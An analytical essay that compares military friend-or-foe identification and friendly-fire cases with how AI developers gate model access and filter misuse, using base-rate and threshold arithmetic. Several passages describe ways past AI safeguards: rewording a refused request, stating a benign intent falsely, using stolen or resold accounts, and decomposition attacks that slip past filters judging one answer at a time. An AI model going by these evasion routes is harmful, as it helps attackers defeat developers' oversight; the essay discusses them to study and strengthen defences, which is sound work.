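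An automated grader scored each answer for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and for safety as either 0 or 1. Multiplying the two gives the answer's "utility", so an unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56 across all three versions, and the average for the 20 models was 0.42. A model can't average 1, because it can often give little safe help with a malicious request. But the models averaged only 0.48 on the ambiguous requests, where an answer can usually be both useful and safe.

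Small changes in wording often affected whether an answer was safe. Each model received the ambiguous request and four rewordings of it. On average, all five answers were safe in 53% of sets, all five were unsafe in 21%, and the answers were mixed in 25%. An attacker who receives a safe but unhelpful answer can therefore sometimes do better by rewording the request.

Vague answers were no safer either. The grader judged 58% of answers that discussed the risky subject only in general terms to be unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. An attacker can still learn where to look from a general account of a system's weaknesses. When a model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, the unsafe share fell to 19%. The researchers also showed models the requests they had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer was appropriate. Sometimes a model chose a limited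 answer or a refusal even though it had not limited its original answer, so better recognition of risk alone would not fix those cases.

These figures are approximate. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the 20 models under test. Its harm scores for answers to ambiguous requests differed from human raters' scores by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the humans differed among themselves by 0.56. Some of the apparent switches between safe and unsafe may therefore come from the grader. Each request was also a single message, so the test didn't cover attacks spread over a long conversation.

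Perfect grading would not solve a more basic problem. The malicious requests in *OpenSafeIntent* reveal their purpose, but a real attacker can send the benign version instead, so a model that responded perfectly to stated intentions would still help a competent liar. The comparison with non-cooperative identification is weak here because a radar that recognises an aircraft by its engines relies on a feature the pilot cannot easily change. Judging intent from text is more like asking an unknown pilot over the radio what he is doing, since the user chooses every word of the message.

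### Accounts and keys

Verified access resembles cooperative identification more closely. The account credential plays the same role as the secret key in an IFF set, since the system trusts whoever holds it. An attacker could obtain either one, so both systems limit the damage by making credentials expire. Anthropic currently accepts API keys, which are strings of characters that programs present in place of a password, for Defense Access only if they expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting them for that tier altogether. OpenAI's requirement for a physical security key makes theft harder, because a criminal who obtains a password remotely still lacks the device.

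AI developers have an easier task than the wartime air forces in two respects. First, a developer can close one customer's account without disturbing the others, whereas a lost IFF key compromises every set that uses it. Second, a captured transponder works without any help from the side that built it, but someone using a stolen account has to send every request through the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for unusual requests and cut the thief off. This second advantage is smaller where the developer keeps fewer records, and some organisations with an exemption can use Anthropic's programme internally with no data retention.

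A legitimate user excluded from an access programme is like an ally without a transponder. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red or for Anthropic's two higher tiers, however skilled they are. Anthropic also considers whether someone might divert an applicant's access or force the applicant to hand it over, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Similar worries made it hard to share IFF equipment with temporary partners in the 1991 coalition. Wybitul warns that a certificate available only in some countries would shut out legitimate researchers elsewhere, and suggests approving them manually.

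Some exclusions may be errors. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes getting into Anthropic's programme immediately but not into OpenAI's, despite passing its identity check. The researcher suspected a bug, and support staff could not help. OpenAI tells applicants that passing the identity check does not guarantee approval, so this single account cannot show whether the system malfunctioned or rejected the researcher for another reason.

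An excluded defender is in less immediate danger than an unequipped ally, whom a friendly gunner may shoot. The defender can still use the ordinary models or work without them. Any harm comes later, if an attacker finds a flaw that the defender would have found first, and it falls partly on other people.

### Resold access

OpenAI's contract forbids customers from sharing or selling their credentials or the capabilities those credentials unlock. The terms in OpenAI's application form also require customers to report suspected misuse immediately. Such terms give OpenAI grounds to act against a customer who breaks them, but they do not physically prevent a sale.

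There is good evidence of a trade in model access. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen the rise since September. The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Much of this software began as tools for testing defences. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer cannot check who is using it.

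The NCSC's warning groups open models with resellers, so the share of attacks that relied on resold access is unknown. It also does not establish that the resellers were offering verified accounts. They may have been selling ordinary access, to which the developers' standard safeguards would still apply. The warning is evidence that developers do not fully control who uses accounts on their systems, but it does not measure how well the checks for verified users work.

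Open models also limit the IFF comparison. An enemy pilot who cannot pass as a friend may be shot down, but an attacker who fails an identity check can switch to an open model, though perhaps a less capable one. Verified access can therefore deny attackers only the extra capability that restricted models have over the best models they can get elsewhere.

### An account is not an intention

A genuine credential, even when used by its rightful owner, is weak evidence of what the owner will do next. An IFF reply has the same limitation, but it matters less there because aircraft rarely change sides mid-flight. A security tester whose job and identity are genuine can use the same account to test a client's network and to break into a stranger's. Employees who have passed every check can also later become resentful, fall into debt or give in to threats.

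Proof of a tester's identity doesn't show whether a test is legitimate, because breaking into a computer system is a crime unless the owner has agreed to it. Anthropic therefore asks company and government red teams, which attack systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test beforehand. This confirmation still relies on the customer's word, though a false statement could be grounds for removal and useful evidence in an investigation.

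For this reason, developers do not rely on credentials alone. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent in every tier, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place even for Daybreak Red. A credential, like a friendly reply in combat identification, is only one piece of information, so an account that suddenly starts probing a hospital's network deserves attention regardless of who owns it.

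Supporters of verified access accept that the checks are imperfect. OpenAI tells applicants that the checks cannot prevent all misuse but can reduce the risk considerably alongside its other safeguards. An attacker without a suitable identity has to steal one, buy one or corrupt someone who has one. Each option takes time or money and risks discovery, and the attacker may have to repeat it when the developer closes the account. Even a false identity links a series of requests, which may let investigators recognise a decomposition attack that no single request would reveal.

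This reply is strong where the restricted model offers something attackers can't easily get elsewhere, but weaker for routine attacks. According to Martin, the NCSC found that the AI agents were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and did not give the typical attacker any new capability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack capabilities spread widely. Verified access may lengthen that window, but defenders still have to use it to repair their systems. The NCSC judged that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

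## What a missing reply or a missing warning means

A correct IFF reply or a verified account is good evidence that someone is a friend, but a missing one is harder to interpret. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a case from the Battle of Empress Augusta Bay, in the Solomon Islands in 1943. The US cruiser *Montpelier* received orders to fire at a ship at given coordinates. Its commander was not sure whose ship it was, so he had the first salvo aimed to miss and listened to the radio for two minutes in case anyone complained. Nobody did, so the *Montpelier* began firing to hit. The target was the American destroyer *Spence*, whose crew noticed this time and called for a ceasefire before the shells did any damage.

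IFF has the same limitation. It can identify friends but not enemies. If only friends have the right equipment and key, a correct reply proves that an aircraft is friendly. But an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a friend whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with an old key, or an airliner that has no military transponder.

### How much silence tells a shooter

The probability that a silent aircraft is an enemy depends on how many enemies are in the area. Let e be the share of enemies among all the aircraft, f the share of friends, and q the chance that a friend fails to reply. If enemies never reply, the silent aircraft consist of all the enemies (e) and a fraction of the friends (f × q). The probability is the enemies' share of that silent group:

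P(enemy | silence) = e / (e + f × q)

Suppose that one friend in ten fails to reply, so q is 10%:

| Enemies in 100 aircraft | Silent enemies | Silent friends | Chance that a silent aircraft is an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| 1 | 1 | about 10 | 9% |

The transponders are equally reliable in every row, but a missing reply is strong evidence of an enemy in the first row and weak evidence in the last. The Office of Technology Assessment expected American forces to face conditions like those in the last row, where they had overwhelming air superiority and an unidentified aircraft was probably friendly. In the 2003 war, when Patriot missiles shot down allied planes, no Iraqi aircraft flew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. That means e was zero, and an aircraft that didn't reply could not have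 been Iraqi.

More reliable transponders make silence more informative. If q falls from 10% to 1%, the chance in the last row rises from 9% to 50%. But q also depends on what pilots do. If every friendly pilot switches off the transponder over enemy territory, q is 100% and silence doesn't change the probability at all. Asking again doesn't help in that case, because a transponder that is off never replies. It helps only with chance failures, such as a garbled signal.

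Neutral aircraft also make silence weaker evidence of an enemy. If 10 of the 90 friends in the middle row are instead airliners without military transponders, the silent group consists of 10 enemies, 8 friends and 10 airliners, and the chance that a silent aircraft is an enemy falls from 53% to 36%. Spoofing makes a reply less reliable as a sign of a friend. If one enemy in five in the first row can fake a reply, 10 of the 55 aircraft that reply are enemies.

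These numbers help explain why the Office of Technology Assessment said 90% reliability would be adequate for an identification system used as a last check, but "disastrous" for one that replaced existing procedures. A last check covers only targets that the crew already has reason to think are hostile, so e is high. A crew that relied on the system alone would treat one friend in ten as a target.

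### When to fire at an unknown target

A shooter also has to consider the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the target is an enemy, F the cost of hitting a friend and M the cost of sparing an enemy. Firing is a mistake if the target is a friend, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding fire is a mistake if the target is an enemy, so its expected cost is p × M. Firing is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

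p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Hitting a friendly aircraft is just as bad near a carrier as over central Europe, but sparing an enemy is much worse near a carrier. If M is four times F for the carrier's defenders, their threshold is 20%. Area defenders have further layers of defence behind them, so suppose that their M is only a quarter of F, which gives a threshold of 80%. In the first row of the table, where a silent aircraft is 91% likely to be an enemy, both groups should fire. In the last row, at 9%, neither should. In the middle row, at 53%, the carrier's defenders should fire and the area defenders should wait, so their default rules differ even though they have the same evidence.

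Fear lowers the threshold for firing because a shooter in danger includes his own life in M. A Pentagon diagram, reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, plots a shooter's confidence that the target is an enemy against his sense of danger. A shooter who feels safe waits until he is almost certain that the target is an enemy, while one who feels in immediate danger fires unless he is almost certain that it is friendly.

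Recent experience can also change the shooter's estimate of p. In training exercises, an air defence crew that has just come under attack is more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. This is sometimes reasonable, since attackers often come in groups. Fighter pilots follow a similar rule, called "guilt by association", and assume that if one aircraft in a formation is hostile, the others are too. The rule fails when one of the others is a friendly fighter chasing the enemy.

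Figures on range also show the effect of danger. At the US Army's National Training Center, friendly fire became less likely as the range shortened, as one would expect if closer targets are easier to recognise. But it became common again at very short range, because crews fight that close only in desperate and confused conditions. In air defence training, crews with the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. A Vulcan gun crew cannot fire at a jet until the jet is almost overhead, which leaves little time to decide.

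Commanders can make the decision easier by restricting where friendly aircraft fly. They often reserve strips of airspace for missile batteries and let friendly aircraft enter only along corridors, which they move frequently so that the enemy cannot learn the route. As long as friendly pilots follow these rules, f should be close to zero in the rest of the strip, so an unknown aircraft there is probably an enemy.

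### Why stricter rules can cost lives

The Office of Technology Assessment illustrates its warning about overly strict precautions with a chart. As precautions tighten, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so that total losses first fall and then rise. The chart is schematic and has no numbers, so it cannot show how strict precautions should be to minimize total losses in any real war.

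The firing threshold explains the shape. When a commander starts to raise the certainty that crews need before they fire, the first targets they spare are those least likely to be enemies, so the rule saves many friends and lets few enemies go. As the required certainty rises further, enemies make up more of the spared targets. If F and M are both measured in friendly losses, total losses are lowest when the required certainty equals F / (F + M). Unlike a stricter rule, better identification can reduce both kinds of loss, because it lets crews spare more friends without sparing more enemies.

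The rules for firing Patriot missiles at aircraft were very strict in the 1991 Gulf War. Commanders kept Patriot batteries on "weapons hold" against aircraft throughout the war, an order not to fire at them. Friendly aircraft repeatedly strayed into the army's air defence areas, but ground-based missiles shot none of them down. The order also meant that Patriot, which became famous for its use against Scud missiles, played essentially no part in defence against aircraft. This did little harm because coalition fighters already controlled the sky. Against a strong air force, the same order could have led to more deaths than it prevented.

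Critics alleged that strict identification rules in that war had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down a US jet. In 1992 the Pentagon said it was not certain what had brought the jet down but believed it was a surface-to-air missile.

An enemy can also take advantage of caution. In January 1945, German tank crews near Osheim waited for an American artillery barrage to begin and then fired on the leading American battalion. The Americans thought their own shells were falling short and stopped the barrage. The division later adopted a rule that gunners should finish a planned barrage whatever the forward units reported. The rule may have contributed to subsequent friendly fire.

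### The B-1B strike of June 2014

On the night of 9 June 2014, American and Afghan troops near Arghandab in Afghanistan were waiting for helicopters when they came under fire. Six soldiers moved to higher ground without telling their commander. They were wearing infrared strobes, a form of cooperative identification invisible to the naked eye. The crew of a B-1B bomber overhead looked for the strobes with a targeting pod, a camera system mounted on the aircraft.

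According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC’s Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths*, the crew reported seeing no strobes. The ground commander and the controller guiding the aircraft from the ground mistook the soldiers' muzzle flashes for the enemy's, and the controller directed the bomber to attack. Its two 500-pound bombs killed all six men, five Americans and an Afghan.

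The pod could not detect infrared strobes. The pilots' night-vision goggles could, but only within about 7,000 metres, the Air Force Times (2014) reported. For the pod, q was therefore 100%. Every friendly soldier would have appeared unmarked, so the missing strobes gave the crew no information about whose muzzle flashes they were seeing. Yet according to The Washington Times (2014), the investigation found that the ground team had chosen the target "based solely" on the lack of friendly signals. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the crew had assured the controller that they could see strobes.

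People have disagreed about how much to blame the equipment. Military investigators concluded that the deaths were avoidable if the team had understood its equipment, followed standard tactics and communicated effectively. A later television report raised the question of whether the pod was really to blame. In *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018), the crews replied that the pod's inability to detect strobes was not unique to the B-1, since other aircraft carry the same pod. The strike might have been prevented by a pod that detected strobes or by a crew that knew its pod could not. Testing the pod on soldiers wearing strobes in a known position would have revealed the problem.

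### The Tower 22 attack of January 2024

Before dawn on 28 January 2024, a drone hit the living quarters of Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two anonymous officials who said the defenders might have confused the attacking drone with an American one returning to the base at the same time. If so, this was a clear case of sparing an enemy for fear of hitting a friend.

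Later findings do not support that version. The following week, The Washington Post reported an initial military assessment that the defenders had probably not detected the drone, perhaps because it flew low. The full investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) described from a heavily redacted copy of the report, found otherwise. At 5.30 a.m. the watch team was following the American drone as it came in to land. A minute later an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south, but the team and its surveillance camera were still focused on the American drone. The explosion came at 5.35.

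The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Members of the watch team said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. The radars did not indicate whether an object was a drone. The friendly drone may therefore have distracted the team, but the account of the investigation does not mention anyone identifying the attacker as friendly. The team in effect treated an unknown object as harmless by failing to assess it.

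The first reports focused on why nobody had shot the drone down. The base had no weapon that could do so, only electronic systems that might disable or divert it, and higher command had refused a request for something better four months earlier. But the watch team could have told everyone to take cover. The threshold for an alarm is much lower than the threshold for firing, because a false alarm only interrupts people's sleep. If missing an attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula sets the alarm threshold at 1/101, so even a 1% chance that the object was hostile would justify waking the base. About 90 minutes earlier, the base had received a warning that militias were discussing a drone attack.

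The investigation also found reasons why nobody gave the order. The night crew were working 12-hour shifts, were unsure of their responsibilities and did not feel empowered to make important decisions.

### Headlines without warnings

Social media companies also attach warnings to some headlines and not others. This can make the headlines without warnings more believable, whereas an aircraft becomes more suspicious when it does not reply.

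Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, called this an implied truth effect. A reader may take the lack of a warning as a sign that fact-checkers have examined a headline and found it true, when in fact they have never looked at it. If x is the share of headlines that are false and c is the share of those that receive a warning, and if true headlines never receive one, then:

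P(false | no warning) = x × (1 − c) / (x × (1 − c) + 1 − x)

If half of all headlines are false and fact-checkers flag three quarters of the false ones, a headline without a warning has a 20% chance of being false. If they flag a tenth, the chance is 47%, barely below the 50% for all headlines. A reader who believes the checkers flag more false headlines than they do will trust headlines without warnings too much.

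In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw half of the false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the group with warnings, marked false headlines averaged 0.187, while unmarked ones averaged slightly higher than in the first group, at 0.229. True headlines were also rated higher in the group with warnings, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. Of the participants in that group who were asked about the unmarked headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

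The implied truth effect was about a third as large as the effect of the warnings themselves. If neither effect changed with the number of warnings, labeling fewer than about a quarter of false headlines would raise the average belief in them. This estimate is rough because readers who see fewer warnings may be less likely to assume that someone has checked the unlabeled headlines.

The second experiment used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content online, said which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. Sixteen of the headlines were false, and in two of the three groups 12 of these carried the stamp. One of those two groups also saw the word "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines.

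| False headlines | Share that participants would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No stamps on any headline | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, while others carry "FALSE" | 36.2% |

Adding "TRUE" stamps eliminated and slightly reversed the implied truth effect, because readers could now see that an unstamped headline had not been checked.

The warnings were still useful overall. The group that saw only "FALSE" stamps would have shared about 21% of all the false headlines, stamped and unstamped, compared with 29.8% in the group without stamps. Trusting the unstamped headlines more was also reasonable. The researchers had told participants that three quarters of the headlines had been checked, and only 4 of the 20 unstamped ones were false. The harm is that those four gained undeserved credibility.

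### Labels on AI-generated content

Labels that mark content as AI-generated are even easier to misread, because they describe how something was made and not whether it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired both AI-generated and human-made pictures with true and false claims. Participants partly used the labels as a guide to truth. When the AI-generated pictures were labelled, people were less likely to believe the claims posted with them, whether true or false, and more likely to believe false claims posted with human-made pictures.

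Earlier research on labelled pictures had used only misleading AI-generated images, so it could not have found these side effects. Studies of text have mostly measured how a label affects the labelled text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people thought a labelled text less accurate and were less interested in the policy it described, but their support for the policy did not change significantly. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a policy message written by AI. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. This made no significant difference to how persuasive the message was. A label can therefore make readers doubt a text without making it less persuasive. These results do not show how readers judge an unlabelled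 text when they see it alongside labelled ones, which is where an implied truth effect could appear.

A missing AI label is weak evidence that a person made the picture. Many platforms rely on users to disclose AI-generated content, which a deceiver has no reason to do. Some also check the file for a signed record of the picture's origin, which AI tools can attach, but a screenshot doesn't keep that record. When someone uses an AI picture to deceive, the chance that it has no label may therefore be close to 100%.

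### What an unflagged answer shows

The same reasoning applies to an AI misuse filter. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and the filter catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Of 100,000 answers, 100 are dangerous and 10 of those get through, so an unflagged answer has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. That chance is low mostly because nearly all users ask for harmless things. Now suppose half of the requests from a group of suspicious accounts seek dangerous answers, and skilful wording cuts the share the filter catches to 10%. An unflagged answer to one of these accounts has a 47% chance of being dangerous. A developer who measures a filter on ordinary traffic may therefore greatly overestimate how safe an unflagged answer to an attacker is.

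A filter may also be unable to detect some kinds of danger, as the B-1B's pod could not detect strobes. If it examines one answer at a time, it can correctly pass every step of a decomposition attack, because the answers are dangerous only in combination. Developers can look for such blind spots by testing the filter on examples they know are dangerous, including disguised ones.

Even a perfect misuse filter would not check whether an answer is true. It might rightly pass faulty software or a mistaken account of a medicine's side effects, because neither is an attempt at misuse. The headline experiments suggest that some users could assume an answer is reliable because the system didn't refuse, but those experiments tested visible warnings on news, and many chatbot users may not know that a filter exists. A system could reduce the ambiguity by stating whether it had checked an answer and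 for what, since "checked for cyberattack instructions" is a much narrower assurance than "checked".

The firing threshold also applies to requests that a filter cannot classify. If a request could help with a biological weapon, M is so large that the developer should act like the carrier's defenders and refuse unless the user can show a legitimate purpose. For a routine security question, the developer can be more lenient, like NATO's area defenders, because later safeguards such as account monitoring may catch an attacker. Unlike a gunner, a developer can also ask for proof of identity or hold the answer for review. These steps burden an honest user less than a refusal does, so the developer can use them at a much lower level of suspicion.

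## From avoiding friends to finding enemies

A missing reply rarely justifies firing, so a crew that wants to attack at long range needs positive evidence that its target is hostile. American crews over North Vietnam had no such evidence for most of the war. Their main fighter, the F-4 Phantom, carried the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that could reach aircraft more than ten miles away at night or through cloud. *The Shootdown of Trigger 4* (Harmer and Anderegg, 2001), an official US Air Force study, reports that crews soon realised that shots beyond visual range often endangered other Americans more than the enemy, so they went back to identifying targets by eye.

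This left most of the missile's range unused. CSBA, an American defence research institute, calculates that a pilot scanning the sky has less than an even chance of spotting an approaching aircraft until it is within two or three miles. Ordinary IFF could not reliably identify enemies beyond that distance. On a typical day, a few North Vietnamese MiGs (Soviet-designed fighters) might be flying among hundreds of American aircraft, and the electronics of the 1960s failed so often that an aircraft that didn't reply was probably American.

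### How Combat Tree worked

The Air Force's solution was to look for a signal that only the enemy sent. North Vietnamese pilots flew under close direction from controllers on the ground, who tracked them using the Soviet transponders in their aircraft. Israel recovered some of these transponders from MiGs it shot down in 1967. The following year the Air Force began a programme called Combat Tree to build a matching interrogator, and by 1971 it had fitted the device to some F-4s.

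The weapons officer in the F-4's back seat could use Combat Tree in two ways. In passive mode, it picked up a MiG's transponder replies to North Vietnamese radar and displayed them on the officer's screen, without revealing anything about the F-4. In active mode, the F-4 sent the radar's signal itself, and the MiG's transponder replied as it would have to its own side. The British had used the same trick against German night fighters.

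Next, the pilot flew towards the reply until the F-4's radar could pick up the MiG's echo, and the weapons officer locked the radar onto it. The lock was necessary because the Sparrow homed on radar energy reflected from the target, not on the transponder's reply. The crew could then fire without seeing the MiG if they were certain that no friendly aircraft were ahead. Combat Tree helped them check this with a separate mode that interrogated American transponders.

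CSBA reports that Combat Tree could identify a MiG up to 60 nautical miles (about 69 miles) away, three times as far as the F-4's radar could detect one. Few aircraft had it. The fighter wing at Udorn in Thailand had about eight F-4s equipped with it, and preferred to put them at the front of a formation, with gun-armed F-4s as wingmen.

With Combat Tree, an American aircraft with a broken transponder no longer looked hostile, because it would not reply in the Soviet code. But the missile followed whatever the radar had locked onto, which in a crowded sky might not be the aircraft that Combat Tree had identified from its reply. Air Force and Navy fighters entered North Vietnam from different directions and used different radio frequencies, and formations often became separated, so crews could seldom be sure who was in front of them.

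### What it achieved in 1972

On 10 May 1972, four F-4s waited at low altitude west of Hanoi for a group of MiG-21s. The leader, Major Robert Lodge, had Combat Tree and, according to an article on Magzter, permission to fire without identifying his target by eye. According to HistoryNet, Lodge and his wingman fired Sparrows head-on at seven miles, and each received credit for a MiG. North Vietnamese accounts suggest that one of the two MiGs returned home damaged. Shortly afterwards, another enemy fighter came up behind Lodge and shot him down with cannon fire, killing him.

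Such attacks remained rare. Higby (2005), in *Promise and Reality*, a paper written at the US Air War College, counts the radar-guided missiles that American fighters fired in the two main periods of air combat, taking five nautical miles as the limit of visual range:

| Period | Radar-guided missiles fired | Fired beyond visual range | Kills beyond visual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–68 | 321 | 33 | 0 |
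| 1971–73 | 276 | 28 | 2 |

Shots beyond visual range made up about 10% of the total in both periods, so Combat Tree did not visibly change how the whole force fought. It may have changed how the few equipped crews fought, but the table does not separate them from the rest. Higby adds that there is a slight chance one of the two kills was an American F-4.

Better identification also could not make up for a poor missile. Before the war, testers expected the Sparrow to hit 71% of the time. Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*, puts its success rate between 1965 and 1968 at less than 9%. The testers had mostly fired it at drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre, and they had artificially strengthened many of the drones' radar echoes.

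The Air Force's results improved sharply in late 1972, but Combat Tree is unlikely to be the main reason. It was already in service in June and July, when Air Force F-4s shot down 8 MiGs and lost 13 aircraft. *Making a MiG-Killer* (Hankins, 2019) credits Teaball, a centre in Thailand that combined radar data with intercepted North Vietnamese radio messages and told American pilots where the MiGs were. Between August and October, Air Force F-4s shot down 21 MiGs for 6 losses. Teaball had directed the pilots to 13 of the 21, and it was out of order during five of the six losses. This suggests that Teaball helped, though the numbers are small and other things changed that summer too.

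North Vietnamese pilots responded to Teaball by switching off their transponders. This would also have hidden them from Combat Tree, but it cut them off from their ground controllers, who had been their chief advantage. So the Americans could gain from exploiting the transponders even without firing.

### The loss of Trigger 4

On 29 July 1972, American aircraft flew northeast of Hanoi to scatter chaff, metallic strips that clutter radar screens, ahead of an attack on two railway bridges. Four F-4s with the callsign Cadillac went in first to look for MiGs. Two more groups of four, Pistol and Trigger, escorted the aircraft carrying the chaff. Only the leader of Cadillac had Combat Tree. In a fight lasting a few minutes, the leaders of Cadillac and Pistol each claimed a MiG, and the fourth Trigger aircraft went down in flames. Its two crew members parachuted and spent eight months as prisoners.

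Some pilots suspected that Cadillac 1 had shot down Trigger 4. An Air Force Reserve colonel who investigated in the 1990s had good reasons to think this highly probable. Intelligence records suggested that only two MiGs had taken off and that one had landed safely, so at most one could have been shot down, but American crews had claimed two. Cadillac 1's crew had never seen the aircraft they fired at. In 2000 Trigger 4's pilot asked the Air Force for a full inquiry. Its investigators contacted 27 people and obtained recordings from five cockpits. The flights had used different radio frequencies, but two of the tapes contained the same message from the emergency channel, so technicians could align all five to the second.

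The recordings show Combat Tree working well at first. Cadillac 1's weapons officer picked up replies from 60 miles away. Red Crown, a US Navy ship that tracked aircraft by radar and other intelligence, directed the flight towards a group of MiGs to the southwest. The officer followed that group's transponders until he could lock his radar onto it at about 10 miles. Just as Cadillac 1 was about to fire, Cadillac 4 radioed that he had been hit. His instruments showed no damage, but the MiGs moved off the edge of the radar screen while the two pilots discussed it.

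When the officer found a target again, it was a different group, though he did not know this. He told his pilot that the new contact was not "squawking", meaning that its transponder was not replying. The recording does not make clear whether he meant an American transponder or a Soviet one. What followed took less than a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:18:24 | Cadillac 1's weapons officer reports the contact 8 miles ahead |
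| 13:18:26 | The pilot asks Red Crown whether it is hostile |
| 13:18:33 | Red Crown confirms that it is, but places it 5 miles away and on a different bearing |
| 13:18:48 | Cadillac 2 reports seeing a MiG ahead |
| 13:18:51 and 13:18:58 | Cadillac 1 fires two Sparrows |
| 13:19:04 and 13:19:09 | The Sparrows explode |
| 13:19:20 | A missile hits Trigger 4 |

Harmer and Anderegg conclude that a MiG-21 shot down Trigger 4. Cadillac 1's second missile exploded 11 seconds too early to have done it. Cadillac 1's target was crossing from right to left, while Trigger 4 was turning right, and Cadillac 1 was too far away to catch it. Two Trigger airmen saw a MiG behind them just before the missile struck, and the North Vietnamese air force credited one of its pilots with an F-4. As for the missing MiG, Red Crown and Cadillac 1 had both tracked more than one group, and North Vietnamese fighters sometimes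 took off in radio silence to avoid American eavesdroppers.

The evidence that Cadillac 1 hit a MiG is weaker. It depends heavily on Cadillac 2's pilot, who watched the missiles and was still certain 29 years later. The investigators admit that, without witnesses, the radar evidence would also have fitted a shot at a bundle of chaff. The film from Cadillac 1's radar screen, which might have shown what Combat Tree identified, has disappeared.

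No surviving evidence shows that Combat Tree identified the aircraft that Cadillac 1 fired at. The crew relied on Red Crown, whose reported position did not quite match their own, and a wingman saw a MiG only three seconds before the first launch. Combat Tree had identified the earlier group, which escaped. Its leader shot down Trigger 4 two minutes after Cadillac 4's false alarm.

Trigger 4 was therefore lost partly because an attack on a correctly identified enemy broke down, although given the Sparrow's record, the attack would probably have failed anyway. Communication also broke down. Trigger 4's weapons officer twice reported unidentified aircraft behind him, but nobody acknowledged the calls. Trigger 3 mistook Pistol's F-4s for pursuers and had the flight turn right and then left again, which let the MiGs close in. When he saw a real MiG, he shouted a warning to the wrong callsign.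 Trigger's crews were on a different frequency from Cadillac and could not hear what Red Crown was telling Cadillac about the MiGs.

Identifying aircraft by eye was unreliable too. Moments after firing, Cadillac 1's pilot saw some F-4s, called them "bad guys" and began to line up a heat-seeking missile before he recognised them as friendly.

### Naming the type of aircraft

Combat Tree worked only while enemy aircraft had their transponders on. Other methods identify an aircraft by features that its pilot cannot switch off as easily. The simplest is to magnify the crew's view of it. Some later F-4s had a stabilised telescope and television camera on the left wing. According to CSBA, crews could use it to identify a fighter at ten miles or more and a large aircraft at 50 to 80 miles. It needed a clear line of sight.

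The Office of Technology Assessment describes three methods that use radio waves. One is to intercept the target's own transmissions. Each type of radar sends pulses of a characteristic frequency, shape and rhythm, so a receiver can match them against a library of known radars. This doesn't work on an aircraft that keeps its radio and radar off, but an opponent might be able to provoke the aircraft into transmitting, for example by appearing to threaten it.

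Another method, jet-engine modulation, identifies an aircraft by its engines. A jet's air intakes reflect radar well, and some of the waves bounce off the spinning blades inside. The moving blades slightly alter the frequency of the echo at a regular rate, equal to the number of blades multiplied by the number of turns per second. A fan with 30 blades that turns 100 times a second, for instance, disturbs the echo 3,000 times a second. Fighter engines have smaller, faster fans than transport engines, so the method should at least distinguish a fighter from a transport.

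But it identifies the engine rather than the aircraft. American F-16s don't all use the same manufacturer's engine. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use essentially the same engine, so an echo from the blades cannot reliably distinguish them. The radar also needs a suitable angle into the intake, which it may not get in a turning fight.

High-resolution radar is meant to pick out the shape of the aircraft itself. An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and is about 300 metres long. Because the pulse has to travel out and back, two surfaces must be about half that length apart, or 150 metres, for their echoes to separate, so a whole fighter appears as a single blip. A pulse of 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) is 3 metres long and can separate surfaces 1.5 metres apart, enough to divide a 15-metre fighter into about ten slices. A computer compares the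 strength of the echo from each slice with a catalogue of known aircraft.

That catalogue is difficult to compile. An aircraft's pattern differs from the front, the side and below, and may change with the weapons it carries. From some angles the Soviet Su-27 resembles the American F-14 or F-16. An enemy who learned which features the computer relied on could try to disguise them, so the catalogue needs as much protection as an encryption key. Allies would have to hand over details of their own aircraft or accept that someone might collect them in secret.

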